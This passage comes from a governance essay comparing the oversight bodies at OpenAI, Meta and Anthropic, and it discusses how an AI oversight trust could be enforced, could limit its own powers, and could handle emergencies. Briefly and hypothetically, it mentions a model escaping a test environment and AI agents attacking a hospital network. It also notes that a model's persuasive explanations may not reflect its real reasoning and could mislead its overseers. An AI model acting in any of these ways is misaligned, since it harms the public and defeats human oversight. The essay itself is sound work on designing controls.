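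No court ruled that OpenAI's board had exceeded its powers, and the board held the votes throughout. The employees made those votes useless by threatening to resign, because an AI company without its researchers is mostly files and rented computers. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable. Resigning in protest usually takes courage, but these employees could expect the same work, the same boss and probably similar pay. Many also stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was in doubt without Altman.

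More formal power wouldn't have helped the directors. They could already dismiss anyone, and even if they had owned a data centre, nobody would have stayed to run it. They needed a successor who wanted the job, an explanation the staff could believe, and perhaps a conversation with Microsoft beforehand. A narrower power, such as delaying one release for thirty days with written reasons, might have served them better, because few employees would have resigned over it.

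Better information might have helped too. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. Directors who hear about their company's most important product that way will find it difficult to build a detailed case against the chief executive.

The episode is less useful as evidence about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It attributed his removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old directors might dispute parts of this. Nobody knows whether the staff would have revolted in the same way if the board had shown them a model trying to escape its test environment.

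The revolt can also be seen more favourably, since OpenAI's board might have been wrong. The argument for limiting a trust's compute relied partly on employees being able to refuse to cooperate with someone who abuses power, and OpenAI's employees used that ability against their overseers. The ability to refuse protects a company from a bad board, but it also protects a bad chief executive from a good board. If AI systems replaced most of the employees, formal votes would matter more than they did in 2023.

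### The OpenAI Foundation's powers since 2025

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can remove them. Formally, this is a stronger power than the Anthropic trust's, because the Foundation's appointees have no other directors to outvote.

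When the new structure took effect, every director of the Foundation except one also sat on the Group's board, and Altman sat on both. A director who thought the Group was behaving recklessly would therefore have had to persuade the Foundation to act against a board with almost the same members as its own. OpenAI did agree that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would have no seat on the Group's board.

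The exception in 2025 was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chaired the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair may attend the Group's board meetings and receive its papers but has no vote. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The OpenAI committee that can stop a release is probably the nearest existing equivalent to the council in the four-organ trust. It covers the most dangerous decisions but not hiring or budgets. Unlike under dual consent, a release goes ahead unless the committee stops it, so a slow or inattentive committee does not delay OpenAI's releases.

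There is little public evidence of how the committee used this power in 2026. Transluce's complete findings will better inform the committee, but they are little help in predicting how it will act. If its members privately persuaded OpenAI to postpone a model, outsiders would have difficulty telling whether the company had made that decision by itself.

The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. After the reorganisation it owned about 26% of the Group, worth roughly $130 billion at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time. If halting a release reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion that it could have given away. It plans to spend on causes such as curing diseases, so its directors could sincerely believe that a profitable release would save lives, a motive that other people would find harder to recognise than a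 selfish one.

The Foundation is much further from the principle of functional necessity in its dealings with outsiders. As a charity with billions to distribute, it can make grants and agreements in many fields unrelated to overseeing the Group. Some potential critics of its oversight could be hoping for a grant. A founder who wanted to follow the principle would put the charitable money in one body and the power over releases in another.

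### Meta's Oversight Board and the trust behind it

The Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. Users can appeal Meta's decisions to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can also refer cases to the Board. The Board's members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and a panel of them decides each full case.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a Delaware trust, which it set up in 2019 with $130 million. It promised another $150 million in 2022. The trustees approve the Board's budget and formally appoint its members. They can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct, but not because of how that member ruled on a post.

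This separates funding from judgment fairly well, since Meta can't take back what it has already given and the trustees can't decide cases. But if the trust has enough money for two years, the Board's existence after that depends on whether Meta, the company it criticises, chooses to pay again. An endowment whose returns covered the Board's costs would solve this. At an annual return of 4%, a board that cost $40 million a year would need $1 billion.

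The charter of Meta's Oversight Board limits the Board to a short list of powers. The Board can ask Meta for the information it needs, interpret Meta's rules, order the company to remove or restore a post, and explain its decision. It can also recommend changes to policy. Meta must obey an order about a post unless doing so could break the law. Meta must respond publicly to a recommendation, usually within 60 days, but can reject it.

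The Board reports that it has issued more than 200 binding rulings and over 300 recommendations, and it considers more than 75% of the recommendations adopted. This is a good record for non-binding advice, but translating a rule into another language counts as much toward the percentage as suspending a head of government. A company will accept the easy recommendations first, and an experienced board may stop making ones it expects the company to reject. If Meta has adopted 75% of 300 recommendations, it hasn't adopted the other 75, and those could include the most important ones.

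### A prime minister's video

The case of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, shows the limits of the binding power. In a speech streamed on his Facebook page in January 2023, he threatened people who accused his party of stealing votes. He told them to choose between the courts and a bat, and said he might send supporters to beat them up. Meta decided the speech broke its rule against inciting violence but left it up because it was newsworthy.

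On 29 June the Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for six months. Meta removed the video, but in late August it declined to suspend the accounts, saying this would fall outside its normal enforcement rules.

| What the Board asked for | Status | What Meta did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the video | Binding order | Removed it |
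| Suspend the accounts for six months | Recommendation | Declined |

Only the suspension might have mattered, because by June the video was more than five months old and anyone it was going to frighten had probably seen it. Hun Sen had about 14 million followers and an election on 23 July. Meta answered about five weeks after the election, when he had already handed the premiership to his son. A right to an answer within 60 days is of little use when, as here, the danger will be over in 24 days.

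The ruling had effects beyond the Board's powers under its charter. Hun Sen lost only one video, but the published decision evidently annoyed him. He left Facebook for the messaging service Telegram around the time of the decision, though he returned within weeks, and his government barred the Board's members from Cambodia.

The Hun Sen case offers a fairly strong argument for giving the Board power over accounts as well as posts, because the company had already agreed that he had broken its rules and only the penalty was left to decide. But a power to suspend any politician's account for months would let the Board affect elections, and it is not accountable to voters. A narrow extension would let it impose a short suspension only where it finds incitement to violence, with a quick review by members who hadn't sat on the case.

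### What the Board can't reach

The Board depends on Meta for its facts. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Facebook (as Meta was then called) 46 questions, of which the company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Later that year the Wall Street Journal revealed how extensively Facebook gave prominent users special treatment under a programme called cross-check, and the Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about it. A right to ask questions is much weaker than a right to inspect, because an AI inspectorate that relied on a developer's answers would hardly know whether the questions the developer left unanswered were the ones about dangers.

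Meta's Oversight Board also decides only a tiny share of the appeals it receives. In 2022 users sent it about 1.3 million appeals, and it published a dozen full decisions, or roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. The Board chooses cases that raise wider issues, so this ratio understates its influence. But that wider influence comes mostly through recommendations, which Meta can refuse.

Meta can make its largest content policy decisions without involving its Oversight Board. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. The Board could overturn individual decisions made under the new rules, but it could not delay the rules themselves. In April the Board said that Meta had acted hastily and asked the company to assess the effects on human rights. An oversight trust would be in a similar position if it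 could veto each release but could not stop the developer from abandoning its safety policy.

The organisation's external action has grown beyond its first task. In 2024 the trust paid to set up Appeals Centre Europe, a separate body that settles users' disputes with several social networks under European law. This was probably a good use of the money, but it is also how a body with a narrow function gradually acquires a second one, because almost nobody would object to such a step.

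### The three compared

The table lists the powers described in public documents. Those documents have gaps, especially for Anthropic's trust, so the actual powers could be greater or smaller than the table shows.

| Power | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation | Oversight Board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Notice of certain major actions | Safety committee's chair sees the Group's board papers; the committee receives some outside findings | May question Meta about a case, but Meta sometimes refuses to answer |
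| Advice | Advises the board and leadership | Can advise, but rarely needs to | Recommends policies, and Meta must reply |
| Appointment | Elects and removes four of seven directors, one of them subject to challenge | Appoints and removes every director | None at Meta |
| Blocking | No direct veto disclosed | Safety committee can halt a release | Can order Meta to remove or restore a post |
| Compute | None disclosed | None of its own disclosed; the company it controls has a great deal | None beyond ordinary office systems |
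| Coercive force | None | None | None |
| External action | Comments in Anthropic's annual report; little else is public | Wide, including grants | Publishes rulings and consults the public; its trust has funded another body |

OpenAI's directors lost because the staff wouldn't follow them. Meta's Oversight Board failed to get Hun Sen suspended because its binding power covered posts, not accounts. If Anthropic's trust loses a vote about the chief executive, the likely cause is a vacant or contested seat. A lack of compute or force was not the main difficulty in any of the disputes described here. The defects are all in powers that an overseer ought to have, and a founder could correct them without adding any that the principle forbids.

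The cases also show that appointing people is an uncertain way to control a decision. The formal power is strong, but the overseer has to act through directors, who in turn act through a chief executive and staff. The Oversight Board's power is very narrow, but it directly decides whether a post stays up. For a trust whose job is to stop dangerous releases, the power held by the OpenAI Foundation's committee looks better than the power to appoint a majority of the board, if the committee's members are independent and can hear directly from inspectors.

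These cases can't show whether narrow powers are enough to stop a dangerous model. Meta usually obeys the Board's orders, but removing one video costs it almost nothing. An order to give up a billion dollars of revenue would be a much better test than 200 orders about posts. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Boston 25 News that the real test for Anthropic comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", and the same is true of the other two.

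The companies also chose to create these overseers and wrote most of the terms. A company that submits to oversight voluntarily is more likely than most to respect it, so the record may make the design look more effective than it is. But a company that writes its own restraints also has an incentive to make them weak, so the record may instead understate how well the design could work.

The evidence that limited overseers don't abuse their position is just as slight. None of the three is known to have used a company's AI systems for its own ends. But if each such body had an independent 63% chance of doing so, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.37^3) of seeing no abuse among three. By the same reasoning, it would take 59 bodies with clean records to lower that 63% to 5%, and even those records would be weak evidence if none of the bodies had yet had access to anything worth stealing.

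## Who enforces the limits and how they are exceeded

Enforcing the charter's limits takes someone who notices a breach and someone who can stop it, and these are often different people. If the secretariat in the four-organ trust rents a data centre in breach of the charter, a court can stop the lease but won't learn of it unless someone sues. The cloud company's sales staff know about the lease but have no reason to complain.

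### Who can see and who can act

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Only what the parties to a case put before it | Stop an act, order one or remove a trustee, once somebody sues |
| Enforcer named in the charter of a purpose trust | Whatever the charter lets it inspect | Sue the trustees |
| Founder | Usually only what the charter reserves for the founder | Sue or replace trustees, if the charter reserves that power |
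| The developer's stockholders | Public filings and the news | Sue the trust or vote to change it, if the charter allows this |
| Legislature | Whatever it can make witnesses hand over | Hold hearings and change the law |
| Second body, such as an outside auditor | The trust's accounts, contracts and computer logs | Report what it finds, or refuse a signature that the charter requires |

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone able to sue discovers an unauthorised lease, and a 95% chance that a court then stops it. The court would then stop the lease in 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of cases. A perfect court would raise this to only 20%, but an auditor who raised the chance of discovery to 80% would raise it to 76%.

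Founders could therefore name the auditor as the trust's enforcer, so that the person who reads the bank statements can also sue. The auditor would need the right to get records directly from banks and lenders of compute, and a legal fund that the trustees can't cut.

The founder is a worse choice when it is also the developer, as at Anthropic and Meta, because a developer has a reason to sue whenever its overseer does its job. A charter could let the developer challenge acts outside the trust's powers, such as the lease, but send complaints about the council's decisions to the review panel. Legislatures have more power than any other enforcer in the table, but they are slow, and a government that wanted a model released could use hearings to frighten the trustees.

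An auditor needs checking too, and so does whoever checks the auditor. This regress matters less if each checker has less power than the body it checks. A corrupt auditor of the four-organ trust could lie in a report or bring a bad lawsuit, but couldn't block a release or access the developer's model.

### Amending Anthropic's trust

The agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets the company enforce it and, according to Morley and colleagues, gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The company is unlikely to sue while the trust has elected most of its board, so enforcement would probably fall to the stockholders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Together they hold roughly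 a tenth of the company, so they may well qualify. A pension fund that bought its first shares in the public offering would have to wait until it had held them long enough.

Stockholders may also be able to change the trust. When Morley and colleagues described the arrangement in 2023, there were three ways to make an amendment that materially altered the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
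- The trustees and the company's directors could agree to it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders, meaning some fraction well above half, could make it without the trustees.

The supermajority is meant as a "failsafe" against the trustees. It grows over time because the company expected to need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful. A threshold that falls over time may also have merit, because a trust over a more powerful company can do more harm, and a rising threshold makes the trust hardest to correct when the company is most powerful.

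The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, records a threshold of 75% of the voting power until November 2025. An automated check rated the entry only partly right because there was another route, through majorities of the founders' and preferred investors' stock. The threshold was planned to rise and may now be above 75%. In October 2026, loops called for the release of the unpublished trust agreement and of a separate voting agreement that might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

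Who holds the votes matters as much as the threshold. If an amendment to the trust counted as a general matter and needed 75%, the founders, who hold 50.1%, would need about half of the other votes (24.9 of the remaining 49.9 points). At 85%, they would need about 70% of them. The public couldn't reach either threshold without the founders. If thezvi is right that the founders need the employees to overrule the trust, the actual vote count probably gives weight to the employees' special shares. Either way, the failsafe depends mainly on the people who run Anthropic, although Morley and colleagues described it as protecting stockholders.

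As an exception, investors could decide the outcome if the founders are split. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. Suppose three founders wanted to keep the trust, three wanted to abolish it and the seventh had left. On a general matter, a public vote of 80% for abolition would then become 80% of the total vote.

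A stockholder vote is also a poor way to tell a bad trust from a good one, because stockholders lose money whether the trust blocks a safe model or a dangerous one. If 85% of votes would go against a trust that was abusing its position and 70% against one that was doing its job at great expense, a 75% threshold would remove only the abusive one. A 60% threshold would remove both, and a 90% threshold would remove neither. The threshold has to fall between the two percentages, which nobody knows in advance.

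Two changes would help more than a better guess at the voting threshold. First, amending the trust without the trustees' consent could require a court to find that the trust had exceeded its powers, so the reason for the vote would matter. Second, the amendment could exclude any decision already before the trust, so that stockholders couldn't abolish the trust to release a particular model. Stockholders might object that a trust can do great damage within its powers, for instance by refusing everything. A court could treat persistent refusal without adequate reasons as an abuse, though judges would then be close to deciding which models are safe.

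The balance will shift again when the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a syndicated Reuters report. This would slow any attempt to take over the elected seats. Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Without that share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but no independent body would choose most of them.

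### How a body outgrows its limits

Taking on **new tasks** is the most respectable way for a body to expand its role, because outsiders often approve each task. A 1978 US law let a panel of judges appoint independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials. In August 1994 the panel appointed Kenneth Starr to investigate President Clinton's connection with Whitewater, a land deal in Arkansas. Starr's remit later grew to include dismissals at the White House travel office and the White House's handling of FBI files. In January 1998 it grew again, to cover whether Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, and others had lied or obstructed justice in a lawsuit against Clinton. Starr's report to Congress that September was almost entirely about the Lewinsky matter.

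The attorney general asked the judges to give Starr this last task, and they agreed. If she had refused, she would have appeared to be protecting the president who had appointed her. An outside approver is therefore a weak safeguard when refusing is more embarrassing than agreeing. The investigation had no budget cap or end date, and it cost more than $50 million. The law itself did have an end date, and Congress let it lapse in June 1999. One could defend each extension, since Starr's office had evidence and staff that a new prosecutor would have lacked. But the argument about staff would apply to almost any task that somebody wants to give an inspectorate.

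Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Rost uses the example of the Roman dictator, who received full authority from the Senate for at most six months to preserve the existing order. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Rost cites Ferejohn and Pasquino, who argue that modern emergency powers have a similar design fault, because the means of ending them are weaker than the means of granting them.

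The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows how emergency powers can continue long after they were first declared, even with an expiry date. A declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents then renewed it every year for more than four decades. Relations with Iran stayed bad, so the renewals weren't necessarily an abuse. But the president both uses the powers and decides whether to keep them, and to end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress normally needs enough votes to override a veto.

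**Implied powers** let a trust expand its authority without any new grant, as in the disputes over the word "necessary". This is easier if others accept the trust's own reading of its charter. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 US Supreme Court decision, judges generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law that it administered. The court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright* in 2024, having come to think, according to Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), that it gave agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight. A charter can adopt the later position by telling judges to listen to the trust's technical explanations but to decide for themselves what the charter means.

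**Dependence on AI tools** may be the hardest kind of growth to notice, because the charter and the staff can stay the same. An inspectorate might begin by using an AI system to search the developer's logs. A year later the system might be choosing which tests to run, and a year after that it might be drafting the council's decisions. If the council changes only 2% of the drafts, either the drafts are very good or the council has stopped reading them. An auditor could test this by adding twenty deliberately wrong drafts. If the council caught only four, the software would in practice be making decisions that the charter assigned to people.

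Rost identifies three ways in which an authority's scope expands, and a remedy for each. Legislatures may give more tasks to an authority that has performed well, so the rules should be hard to change. A crisis may push an authority beyond its mandate, and people then approve what it did because it worked, so the rules for a crisis should exist beforehand. Problems rarely divide neatly between institutions, so somebody independent should decide the boundaries between them. Starr's case came closest to the first of these three, and the remedy would have been a rule requiring a new prosecutor for each new subject.

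### Which safeguards work without the trust's help

A safeguard that relies on the trust's honesty is least useful when the trust is dishonest, and the six safeguards below differ a good deal in how much they rely on that honesty.

| Safeguard | Does it need the trust's cooperation? | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry dates | No, if a bank or lender stops honouring the power on that date | Renewal becomes routine |
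| Budget caps | No, if the funder or bank applies the cap | Someone gives the trust free computing time, or computing gets cheaper |
| Published logs | Yes, unless somebody else also keeps the log | The trust leaves things out |
| Outside audits | Partly; the trust must open its files, but banks and lenders can confirm much of what is in them | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| Technical caps on hardware | No, once installed, if someone else holds the keys | The trust uses other machines |
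| A ban on amending its own powers | No, if courts ignore the unauthorised amendment | The trust reinterprets the old wording instead |

A budget cap is a poor substitute for a cap on compute. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computing after ten years. A cap that rises each year also needs monitoring, because even a 15% annual increase doubles it in five years.

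How well an expiry date limits a power depends on who decides whether to renew it. Suppose a power is no longer needed but comes up for renewal every three months. If an outside body refuses an unnecessary renewal one time in ten, the power has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of being renewed all twelve times over three years. If the body refuses half the time, the chance is about 0.02%. The refusal rate will probably be higher if the trust has to make a fresh case each time.

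Logs are much more reliable when two parties keep them. The university that lends machines to the inspectorate can record how long they ran, and an auditor can compare this with the inspectorate's own account. The trust could then hide extra use only if the university helped. A hardware cap also works best on borrowed machines, because an inspectorate that owned its machines would have physical access to them and plenty of time to remove the cap.

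I would put outside audits and expiry dates first, because an audit can reveal a breach of any of the other limits and an expiry date removes a power even when nobody has found a breach. The ban on self-amendment has almost no downside and should be in every charter, but it won't stop others who are eager to expand a trust's powers, as they were in Starr's case.

### When the council can't meet in time

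At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the inspectorate's monitoring software reports that the developer's AI agents are breaking into a hospital's network. They will reach the machines that run the ventilators in about twenty minutes, but the council needs six hours to assemble.

The founders could prepare for this with a **pre-authorised stop**. The charter would name a trigger, such as agents attacking an outside system, and a single response, such as cutting those agents' internet access for 24 hours. As with the remote switch for training runs, any three of five keyholders could activate the stop, but only after the inspectorate's duty officer had reported the trigger to them. The stop would lapse unless the council confirmed it within those 24 hours. Cutting the agents' connection is better than switching off the whole model, which other hospitals might depend on.

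Three keyholders have to answer their phones, though. If each has an independent 70% chance of responding within ten minutes, the chance that at least three do is about 84%. A paid rota that raised each keyholder's chance to 90% would raise the combined chance to 99%. To stop harm that is only seconds away, the developer would need an automatic cut-off in its own systems.

The alternative is **temporary wider powers**, under which the chair could do whatever seemed necessary for 48 hours. These would help in emergencies missing from the list of triggers, and no list will cover every emergency. The drawback is that the chair would also use them in false alarms. Suppose there is a real emergency every two years and a false alarm every month, or 125 alarms in ten years. If the list covers 80% of each kind, the chair would need the wider powers for the other 25 alarms, only one of them real,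 and would hold nearly unlimited authority for a total of 50 days.

The trust also could do little with the wider powers in twenty minutes unless it already had the means to exercise them. A chair with legal authority to take over the developer's network would still need trained staff, access codes and machines. The trust would have to keep these ready all the time, even though the power itself would be temporary, and functional necessity is supposed to prevent the trust from having them.

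For an emergency outside the list, the duty officer should call the developer's own emergency staff, the hospital and the police. Some of these calls will fail. The founders have to weigh that loss against the risk that a chair will start declaring emergencies to win arguments quickly. The council can propose a new trigger for an outside body to approve, but it should wait some weeks after the emergency, because people who have just been frightened tend to approve too much.

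### A trust whose AI knows more than its trustees

Caputo begins by observing that governments already supervise bodies that know more than they do. Legislatures create expert agencies, and judges review the agencies' decisions without being chemists or economists. Agencies can also drift from their public purpose, much as an AI system can pursue the wrong goal. American administrative law deals with this partly by limiting what a legislature may delegate. The legislature must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and if it wants to delegate a question of major importance, it must say so very clearly.

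The law also regulates how an agency decides. Judges can check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones made up later, even if they can't tell whether the decision was correct. Agencies usually have to announce a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI systems that help to govern AI. For example, a system could research and propose the level of risk at which a company must run full evaluations, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. A system could also decide how to divide a company's staff and computing time for safety tests, with an explanation and human approval for any very large change.

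For the four-organ trust, this would mean letting an AI system choose which logs the inspectors read first but not decide whether a model may go on sale. Reasons are a weaker safeguard with AI than with an agency, because a model can produce a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo, who calls his analysis preliminary, hopes that research into models' internal workings, and monitoring of the reasoning they write down before answering, will eventually provide better assurance than we get from human officials. That may happen, but for now a charter shouldn't treat a well-written explanation as proof.

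Rost is less hopeful, partly because he considers a more extreme case. He imagines a superintelligent system with authority over one limited area of government, such as checking compliance with treaties, which humans can in principle override. He then assesses it on six dimensions. Four have structural failures, meaning that they persist however people build the system:

- **Legitimacy** fails because citizens can't judge reasons that they are unable to understand.
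- **Non-domination**, or freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, fails because people can't effectively contest the decisions of something so much more capable.
- **Subsidiarity** fails because the system can always show that it would do the next job better too.
- **Institutional resilience** fails because everything depends on one system.

Rost thinks better institutions might fix the last two, for example with independently enforced boundaries and several AI systems that check one another. He thinks the first two need new political theory. He classes failures in the remaining dimensions, accountability and corrigibility (whether people can correct the system or shut it down), as dependent on current technology.

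One objection is that a framework built on human understanding was bound to reject a system defined as beyond it. Rost replies that the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, but this only partly answers the objection, because none of those institutions is beyond human understanding. He concedes that the verdict on legitimacy would change if the system were merely opaque and better tools could make its reasoning clear. A trust today is closer to that situation. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a secret commercial formula for predicting reoffending, as long as they were warned about its limits and it didn't determine the sentence. Trustees could use an AI system on similar terms for as long as they could still disagree with it intelligently.

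Rost finds that a trust's safeguards could fail together. Suppose an auditor, a court and a legislature would each miss a serious abuse 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. But if all three need to understand the same AI system's reasoning and none of them can, that figure could be close to 100%, and adding a fourth enforcer with the same difficulty wouldn't help.

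The trustees can reduce this danger by using AI mainly for work whose results people can check. If a system reports that the developer's model can break into a bank, it can supply the attack, and the inspectors can run it on a practice network. If it reports that the model is safe, there may be no comparable test. A trust can therefore rely on a very capable system to find faults long before it can rely on one to clear a model for release. Rost likewise suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results.

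Limits on compute, force and external action are also more reliable than most safeguards, because an auditor can count chips and read bank statements without understanding the software's reasoning. But the auditor probably wouldn't notice if the software had persuaded the council to approve the wrong model.
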